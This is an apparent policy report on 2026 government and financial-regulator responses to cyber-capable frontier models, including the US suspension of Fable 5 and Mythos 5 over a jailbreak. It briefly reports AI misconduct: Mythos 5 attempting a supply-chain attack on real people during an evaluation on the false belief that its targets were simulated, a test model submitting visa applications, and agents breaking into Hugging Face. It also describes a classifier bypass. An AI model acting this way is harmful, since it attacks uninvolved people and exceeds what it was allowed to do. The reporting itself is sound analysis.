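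Neither the UK nor the EU can show that it contained the harm. The Jakarta Post reported that by December AI-assisted attacks had targeted both a UK government department and the European Commission. AISI also had a failure of its own in July, when Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in later simulations the model often justified such attacks by wrongly reasoning that its targets were simulated. Evaluators of dangerous models need the same emergency procedures as the laboratories that build them.

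Both governments disclosed some names and reasons. Two British ministers signed the April letter, and AISI published its results and their limitations. Virkkunen publicly confirmed the EU's information requests, but the recipients remained secret, and neither side disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. Parliament's scrutiny of AISI was slower than AISI's testing. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

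## The United States: from the first briefings on Mythos to the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models, which neither Britain nor the European Union then had the power to do. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Ten days before the restrictions began, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that let developers decide whether to show the government their models before release.

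### A voluntary review, at the second attempt

In April, US officials worried mainly about the harm Mythos Preview could do to essential services. Financial officials met bank chief executives to discuss the model, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials then showed interest in clamping down, and that the White House reportedly stalled the model's rollout to more companies, partly because of a shortage of computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the ten weeks to 30 June working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director's office and the security agencies on the approach behind the order.

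Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, called for a much stricter system, like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Opponents feared that licensing would stifle innovation and help China, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that some supporters of regulation share that fear. Some opponents acknowledged the danger. David Sacks, who has stepped down as Trump's AI "czar" but still advises him, dismisses most warnings about AI as hypothetical, but he conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

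Even a voluntary system was hard to agree on. Trump abandoned an earlier version of the order on 21 May (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*), after technology leaders had gathered at the White House for the signing ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). He worried that the order could "get in the way" of competing with China, according to *Trump ai executive order* (techyes, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

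This was Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening lines, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Developers may give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which officials can use to look for weaknesses in federal systems and critical infrastructure. Commentators disagree about when the 30 days of early access end. According to BGR, they end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), they end at the broader release. If BGR is right, hospitals and software companies in a programme such as Project Glasswing could get a new model up to a month after the government does.

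The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to act. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the signing and before the new process was ready. But the government already knew the models. In the weeks before the launch, federal testers, AISI and private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

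### Eighteen days without the models

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards added for general use. The table combines Anthropic's two statements with two news reports, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

| Date | What the government decided | What customers could use |
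|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No restriction | Fable 5 for the public; Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. | Neither model |
| 26 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". | Mythos 5 for over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models. | No immediate change |
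| 1 July | No new decision | Fable 5 for users worldwide |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday and took effect at once, with no notice to customers. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Officials told Anthropic verbally that the government knew of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company's executives may have had some warning, because Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Bove, who cites that report, gives no date for the request.

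The directive left Americans free to use both models, at home or abroad, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export, and the directive likewise covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer in Chicago could still have used the models. A single business account may also serve thousands of employees, or the users of an app the business has built on the model, and Anthropic may know little about them. With no time to build a checking system, Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everybody.

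Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. These controls would be a lasting burden for an employer with an international workforce, even if the government never issues another such directive.

The immediate loss was limited because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Defenders using Mythos 5 lost more. In an open letter on 15 June, reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, a group of cybersecurity specialists complained that the directive took away defensive tools while attackers could go on using open-weight models. Defenders waited at least two weeks to regain access to Mythos 5, and those outside the first approved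 group waited longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its other domestic and international partners, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was among the organisations still waiting.

### The department's case and Anthropic's reply

The Commerce Department did not publish its technical evidence, but its reasoning is clear in outline. Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards kept those abilities from the public, but researchers at Amazon, which had good reason to want Anthropic's models to succeed, had reported a way round them. Officials could not yet be sure how far the weakness extended, and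 suspending a three-day-old product while they found out would do much less harm than a wave of attacks.

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow, meaning that it unlocked only one kind of behaviour, and that this behaviour was routine defensive work. Its later tests supported this. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

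The argument also depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that slightly succeeds reaches harmless material first. It calls this the safety margin, and had made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass went into the margin but not beyond it. If so, the government withdrew the model over a bypass that unlocked only requests that were probably harmless.

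Anthropic's product was at stake, but its findings are specific, and other laboratories could check them by giving the same tasks to the models it named. The findings also make the suspension of Fable 5 harder for the department to justify, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. However, a worse bypass could exist even if this one is harmless. Anthropic accepts that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and its fuller comparison came only after two weeks of joint work with the government and Amazon.

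Even if the concern was justified, restricting access by nationality was a strange way to address it. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and the directive placed no limit on Americans. The department probably chose export controls because it already had them and could apply them the same day. New York's schools had been in a similar position with ChatGPT, because the list they already had could only block a website or allow it. The order in which the department lifted the controls suggests that it was more worried about wide public access than about citizenship or the strength of the safeguards. It first allowed organisations it trusted to use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and kept Fable 5 from the public for longer.

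To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure resistance to other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the product customers got back was slightly less useful. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's timeline does not show whether the department consulted CAISI before acting. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department would not have consulted it first.

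### Suspicions of political pressure

Some observers thought the directive had little to do with jailbreaks. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people saw the June directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former policy official in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as highly dangerous until a government believed it.

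Anthropic's history with the White House makes it reasonable to suspect a political motive, but there is no direct evidence of one, and the treatment of OpenAI counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to partners approved by the US government and more widely in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz describe this as a response to a request from the administration. Leicht and Phillips-Robins go further and write that the government barred the model's public release. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the White House, so officials were apparently worried about the whole class of models. But Anthropic received an order after launching its model, rather than a request beforehand as OpenAI did.

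Even if the government had no political motive, the directive gave it leverage. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would not like a company whose main product could be suspended on a Friday evening. Personal relations also seem to have mattered in the talks. Amodei stayed in the background while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, and people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced friction. The assessment of a technical finding should not depend on whom the company sends to negotiate.

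### Overreaction or no options

Leicht and Phillips-Robins use the episode to argue that a government without prepared responses will tend to fail in one of two ways. It may overreact because a ban is the only tool it has ready. When civilian agencies lack the staff and procedures to handle a dangerous model, the military and intelligence agencies take over. These agencies favour secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating domestic companies. Or it may be too late for the government to do anything, since it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or advanced chips once they have left the country.

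They add that a developer's executives may hesitate to tell the government that their next model is dangerous if no law requires it and the last company in trouble lost its product overnight. If that model could help someone make a biological weapon, the delay would leave officials less time to prepare defences.

One can answer that the improvised response worked. The suspension lasted 18 days, nobody has linked a serious attack to the bypass, and Anthropic came back with stronger safeguards and four commitments:

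- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass described the two weeks to 26 June as well spent, protecting both security and American leadership. On this view, a brief, forceful intervention achieved more than the spring's long argument over licensing, and companies now know that the government is watching.

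This reply is right that the damage was limited, but it overstates what the suspension achieved. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the first commitment extends an existing practice. The model was also closed, so its developer could switch it off within hours, and the developer had strong reasons to settle. Neither condition would help with an open-weight model released abroad. If other models on sale could do the same things, as Anthropic found, the absence of an attack is not evidence that the ban prevented one.

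The department acted quickly, issuing its directive three days after the launch, but it abandoned that decision within three weeks. As far as the public record shows, it had not written down in advance what would end the restriction. Officials told Anthropic only that they would lift it when their concerns had been met. Lutnick signed the letter of 26 June, so a named official was accountable, but the public never saw the technical reasons.

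For cyber risks, Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting with voluntary reviews through CAISI. But federal testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and this did not prevent the directive. In June, the government lacked a rule connecting the testers' findings to the power to restrict a model. CAISI and the export control office belong to the same department, yet nobody had published what kind of jailbreak would justify a suspension, who had to assess it or how soon the developer could respond.

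Anthropic has proposed part of such a rule. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much skill they take to use, and how easily people can find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about something specific that Friday. But the companies drafting the scale make the products it would be used to judge, and it covers only how severe a jailbreak is, not what the government may do about a severe one.

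In its statement on the night of the directive, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. So the company and its critics in government disagree more about how officials should decide to block a release than about whether they should be able to.

### What outlasted the suspension

The strongest measure still in place is the power the department used in June. In the letter of 30 June that lifted the controls, the department relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. These promises are voluntary in form, but according to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke them or circumstances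 changed.

CAISI has a larger role than before but no veto. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. The Biden administration started this testing, following the example of institutes such as Britain's (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to it in May, the month before Trump's order. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to hire more people and build tests for open-weight models now, because tests of a model's built-in safeguards are of little use once users can remove those safeguards. They doubt that either the government or outside evaluators could yet test every important model before release.

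Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents where the law permits, STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reported. It also asks for a proposed federal definition of the new term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The order itself gives nobody new power over dangerous models, but the definition could become important if later rules apply only to models that meet it.

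On the same day, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to examine the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that the steps might one day become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These measures are useful to have in place before the next surprise, but they help a company govern itself and would not have shown the Commerce Department what to do on 12 June.

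The Super Intelligence Force comes closer to a standing federal arrangement. Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reported that Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry. His appointment fits Leicht and Phillips-Robins's prediction that AI policy would drift towards the security agencies, though the force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

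The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force will commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

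A reporting system would meet one of the needs that became clear in June by giving companies an agreed place to send findings like Amazon's. It would work only if companies trusted the people receiving the reports, but the official building it, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is among those who have publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives.

By December these arrangements had deadlines but few results. On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the accord's signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The White House announced no penalty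 for missing a deadline.

Congress could supply the legal process that Anthropic and its critics both lack. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, after large Democratic gains in November's elections. Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures with support in both parties are more likely to pass, possibly including a duty to report AI incidents to Congress.

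## Banks and their regulators after Mythos

Banks, insurers and investment firms had no say in who could use Mythos Preview, but they had to protect customers' money from anyone who might misuse a model like it. Many were also using AI. They already had risk committees, written limits on disruption and supervisors who ask for proof, so they provide the most direct evidence on whether standing governance helps organisations that use AI. Most of it comes from regulators, who have reported what firms told them but have not measured how well the firms coped.

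### What financial firms already had

In 2021 the United Kingdom introduced rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its services running through a disruption (Alston & Bird, 2026). A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that the rules require a firm's board to approve and regularly review a list of important business services, an impact tolerance for each, and a self-assessment. An impact tolerance is the most disruption to a service that the firm considers tolerable. A bank might decide that its customers can go without card payments for at most 12 hours. The limit applies whatever the cause, so the bank does not need a new one for attacks that use AI.

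Two regulators share most of the supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. In October 2025 they and the Bank published examples of effective responses to cyberattacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that the most mature firms had considered defining tolerable disruption by the value and volume of business affected, as well as by time.

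Large banks also keep inventories of their models, traditionally statistical ones such as those that score loan applications. Addleshaw Goddard lists the PRA's policy on managing the risks of such models among the regulators' existing tools. In the United States, guidance from 2011 led banks to invest in documentation, dedicated teams and regular validation, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Validation is a check that a model works as intended, usually by people who did not build it.

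British firms and authorities already had a forum for discussing shared threats, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). On 14 May 2026 it held a webinar on reducing the risks of frontier AI. It has also issued guidance for firms on the subject, which Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* (2026) discusses. CMORG resembles the standing venues that Mengesha proposed for AI developers, although the webinar does not show that any firm changed its practices.

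### The letters of April and May

Regulators in Australia and Britain wrote to financial firms within six weeks of the Mythos announcement. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote on 30 April. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, followed on 8 May (ASIC, 2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May (Infosecurity Magazine, *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*).

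The British authorities judged that the cyber abilities of frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, and that the models worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. AISI's published tests supported a narrower conclusion about Mythos Preview, which had attacked simulated networks that nobody was defending. The authorities asked firms to act in several areas:

- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set a strategy and oversee the people who manage them.
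- Spending should reflect the threat, including the danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.
- Staff should assess, rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, while controlling the risk that hurried repairs cause failures of their own.
- Firms should know which outside software and services their networks contain, including open-source components, and be ready to repair large numbers of flaws that other people find in them.
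- They should restrict access to systems and data, and consider automated defences that can keep pace with an AI attacker.
- They should be able to recover quickly, and should consider the practices from October 2025.

The authorities added that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. As with the ministers' letter in April, reusing existing advice saved time. The statement carried more weight than that letter because operational resilience rules already bound many of the firms that received it. But it included no deadline for boards, no standard for how quickly to repair a serious flaw, and no finding that should make a board act, such as a test result for a new model, so each firm had to work these out for itself.

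ASIC said more about how boards should decide. Its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) asked firms to confirm that they could make and escalate decisions fast enough for the risk, and that they took account of small flaws that become serious in combination. It also asked them to consider how daily patching would strain the testing and approval of updates. Firms had to put the letter on the agenda of their boards and risk committees, so it should have reached people with the authority to act on it. ASIC could also point to a recent court order for FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million over cybersecurity failures.

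### What APRA found before the announcement

APRA had a head start because it had examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. APRA (2026) therefore shows how ready these firms were beforehand. All of them were adopting AI, and most accepted that APRA's existing standards covered AI's risks, but few had set up working governance for those risks.

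Many directors did not yet know enough about AI to challenge their managers, and boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. Firms had designed their access controls for people and had not adapted them to AI agents. Some employees used AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases, those controls were written policies and after-the-fact checks rather than technical blocks. Repairs did not consistently keep pace with the faster threat. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few firms had tested how they would replace a critical supplier.

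These were large, closely supervised firms with boards, risk managers and internal auditors, but this did not guarantee that they could deal with a new technology. Similarly, the committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required had no measurable effect on ordinary bank risk. However, APRA described its findings in words such as "few" and "many" rather than figures, and did not report whether the better-governed firms had fewer problems.

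APRA told boards to set clear triggers for acting when AI did not work as expected. It told executives to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses and to make someone accountable for each system from design to retirement. It also threatened enforcement against firms that failed to manage the risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. According to their *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), Anthropic's announcement had made the danger clear to many participants. They thought weak arrangements for escalation and delegation could be as disruptive as weak technical controls, because staff may have little chance during a fast attack to refer a decision upwards or settle a disagreement between departments. Participants therefore wanted boards to decide some matters beforehand,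 such as who has authority to act, which services to restore first and how to communicate with customers.

The paper advises boards to treat it as a priority gap if they would have to improvise governance during an incident, debating key decisions for the first time. It also notes that companies may need to apply for an exemption from competition law before sharing commercially sensitive information to defend themselves, a step they might not think of in an emergency.

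The roundtable participants broadly agreed, but not independently, since both regulators had already published letters making similar points. The participants gave opinions about what firms need, and the paper does not compare how firms with and without these decisions in place fared in an actual attack.

### Finding flaws faster than firms can repair them

The FCA then asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for models with cyber abilities. It published the results on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026). The FCA concluded that organisational readiness was the primary challenge. Firms said the value they got depended less on the choice of model than on its "harness", the tools, controls, information and people around it.

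If a model reports a flaw in an old server, a bank needs someone to confirm that an attacker could exploit it, and records that show whether the server supports an important service such as card payments. The bank also needs someone responsible for the server, an engineer to write or install the repair, and a way to test the repair before it goes live. Firms told the FCA that without these, models produce large numbers of findings that are technically possible but hard to check, rank or act on.

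Firms were therefore finding flaws faster than they could repair them. They said that even after experts rejected a substantial share of a model's findings, the genuine flaws could still put great pressure on repair teams. For example, if a model reports 1,000 flaws and reviewers reject 80% of them, engineers still have 200 to repair. A better model might produce fewer false reports, but it would not increase the number of engineers available to repair the genuine flaws.

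Frontier models can also chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, which undermines the common practice of rating each flaw by its severity and repairing the worst first. For instance, one flaw might reveal employees' user names and another might let an attacker guess passwords without limit. Together they could give an attacker access to an account, even though neither looks urgent alone. Several firms had begun to rank flaws by how much disruption the whole chain could cause, which requires them to know how their systems connect.

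Some firms tried a model on a limited task before using it more widely. These trials were partly tests of the firm, and they helped it see:

- where the checking of findings slowed down;
- how ownership of repairs worked in practice;
- whether the process for approving changes could absorb more of them;
- how well security staff could distinguish a theoretical weakness from a credible route of attack.

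A small trial of this kind is an easy way to rehearse. If the bank's own model finds a flaw in a system that nobody is responsible for, the trial can reveal that gap before an attacker exploits the flaw.

The FCA does not say how many firms it consulted. It gives no data on outcomes, such as how long repairs took or how many attacks succeeded, and used no comparison group, so its conclusion about readiness rests on what firms said about themselves. The firms running trials may also have been among the better prepared, and a firm that has tried only one or two models can't easily judge how much the choice of model matters.

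In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got further than earlier models on the same simulated network, which shows that the model matters when the surroundings stay the same. The two findings are compatible because a better model adds little to a bank's defence once the bank has more confirmed flaws than it can repair, but can still help an attacker, who may need only one route in.

The bottleneck is more certain than the FCA's overall conclusion, because others had noticed it independently. APRA described the same difficulty from its work in 2025, and Anthropic came to a similar view during Project Glasswing. Managers appear to have noticed too. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64% of respondents named managing and patching flaws as the part of cyber resilience that had gained most attention because of frontier AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations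 For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience*, 2026). That figure only measures attention, so firms may not yet have hired the engineers.

### Governance added after deployment

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' own use of AI. National Law Review (2026) reported that some firms had deployed AI tools before they set up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions. These firms added governance later, but gaps in accountability remained. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving new uses of AI, which left them with poor records of what they had done and why.

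One firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA believes many firms still invest too little in governance.

One firm in the examples had to redesign a product because its supplier retired the underlying model, while another had designed its service to work with more than one provider. Anthropic's customers had faced a similar problem in June, when the company switched off Fable 5 because of the US directive. A firm with a tested alternative can treat a model's withdrawal as an inconvenience, whatever the reason for it.

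This is the closest any regulator has come to describing prepared and improvising firms side by side, but the FCA chose the examples to illustrate its advice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), they include 20 brief case studies drawn from supervision, industry engagement and the FCA's programmes for testing AI, and the FCA calls them illustrative and non-exhaustive. The examples don't show how common each practice is, or whether the firm with the ethics panel avoided any harm. The clearest disadvantage of improvising in these cases was poor accountability, a measure on which prepared organisations do better almost by definition.

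*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reported a warning from lawyers that the FCA had found failings in how more than 200 companies used AI. If that number is right, the problems are widespread, but it does not show how many companies lacked an escalation route.

Many firms now have AI systems to govern. A week after the examples appeared, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey in which 86% of 196 respondents used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

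### A hole in the rulebook

American banks had some of the most developed procedures for checking models, but these did not extend easily to newer kinds of AI. On 17 April 2026, ten days after the Mythos announcement, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

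The agencies made this exclusion deliberately and with some reason. They wrote the guidance for models whose output is a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default, which a bank can later compare with what happened. A chatbot's answer to a customer is harder to score. Banks had also complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, and extending it to AI could have subjected thousands of new tools to unsuitable checks. The agencies promised to ask banks and others for information about AI before going further.

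But the exclusion came as banks were adopting these systems. American Banker's comment article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argued that the guidance left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

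The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, 201 days later, with a framework that helps its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework covers only the institutions the OCC supervises and creates no new requirements for them.

Rules on cybersecurity, suppliers and operational risk still applied to banks in the meantime. The guidance is about errors in the models a bank uses, so the gap affected decisions about adopting generative AI. Even a version that included generative AI would not have covered how a bank should defend itself against an attacker with Mythos. The revised guidance was also not binding, since the agencies promised not to criticise banks for departing from it. The delay is better evidence that a standing rulebook can fail to cover a new technology than that this failure harmed anyone.

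Britain had a smaller gap in its incident-reporting rules, which do not require firms to report near misses. The FCA and PRA finalised the rules in March 2026, and they take effect on 18 March 2027. Larger firms will have to notify regulators within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, and payment companies within four hours. By October the FCA was saying that reporting would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are valuable when a technology is new because there have been few disasters to learn from. OpenAI's June alert, before its agents broke into Hugging Face, was an early warning of this kind.

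### Extending old processes or creating AI bodies

Most of these regulators want firms to manage AI mainly through their existing risk processes. The FCA does not want firms to treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC does not expect banks to make AI a separate category of risk or to set a separate AI risk appetite (a statement of how much risk they will accept). ASIC told firms to get the basics right instead of reinventing their approach.

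The best argument for using an established risk committee is that it can usually stop a project or release money, and its members know the bank's systems. A new AI committee would have to acquire those powers, perhaps during its first emergency. AI problems also spread across departments: APRA lists cybersecurity, data, privacy, purchasing and legal compliance among the areas that AI risks can involve. A separate body might therefore duplicate the work of several others or have to persuade them all. And when a bank is defending itself, a flaw needs the same repair whether a model or a person found it.

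Old processes can rest on assumptions that no longer hold. A bank that validates a model once a year assumes the model will behave much the same until the next check. But generative systems can give different answers to the same question, and a supplier can change the underlying model between checks. Steptoe notes that the OCC recognises this weakness. APRA found firms relying on checks at a single point in time and treating AI as "just another technology". Many of their risk managers and internal auditors lacked the skills to examine AI.

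Some incidents may not clearly belong to any existing team. A National Law Review (2026) article on the OCC's framework points out that an AI agent with legitimate access could alter customers' records or make unauthorised payments without anyone breaking in. Such an incident might not trigger a response plan that starts when the security team detects an intrusion.

The ethics panel that the FCA praised shows that a separate body can be useful. However, the gap between having committees and being ready in the Sedgwick survey suggests that such bodies can also have little practical effect.

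Whether a bank should create a new AI body or extend an existing one probably depends on the decision it faces. A bank considering whether to adopt a new AI agent usually has weeks to think, and many of the questions are new, so a specialist panel can add knowledge that the risk committee lacks. A bank whose payment system has a newly published flaw may have only hours. Its security team already knows what to do, and an AI committee would only delay the response. Even for adoption, the panel needs the backing of a body that can refuse a deployment. The need for such authority fits the evidence from 2008, when banks whose risk managers had more standing lost less. This view is still a judgement, because none of these regulators has compared banks that created AI bodies with banks that extended their old ones.

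### The consultation of November 2026

On 19 November the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published draft guidance on how firms should manage cyber risk. Firms had reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). That total does not show how many involved AI, and it is too small to establish a trend.

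The draft creates no new rules, but it goes further than the May statement. It makes the board accountable for governing cyber risk, and directors should receive information on matters such as the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Firms should also be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch if an attacker may have corrupted the backups. They would measure themselves against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, an existing list of the outcomes that good security should achieve. The regulators intend to use the guidance when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules, so ignoring it would be riskier than ignoring the American guidance on models. In their cost analysis, they assume that some firms will find gaps to repair.

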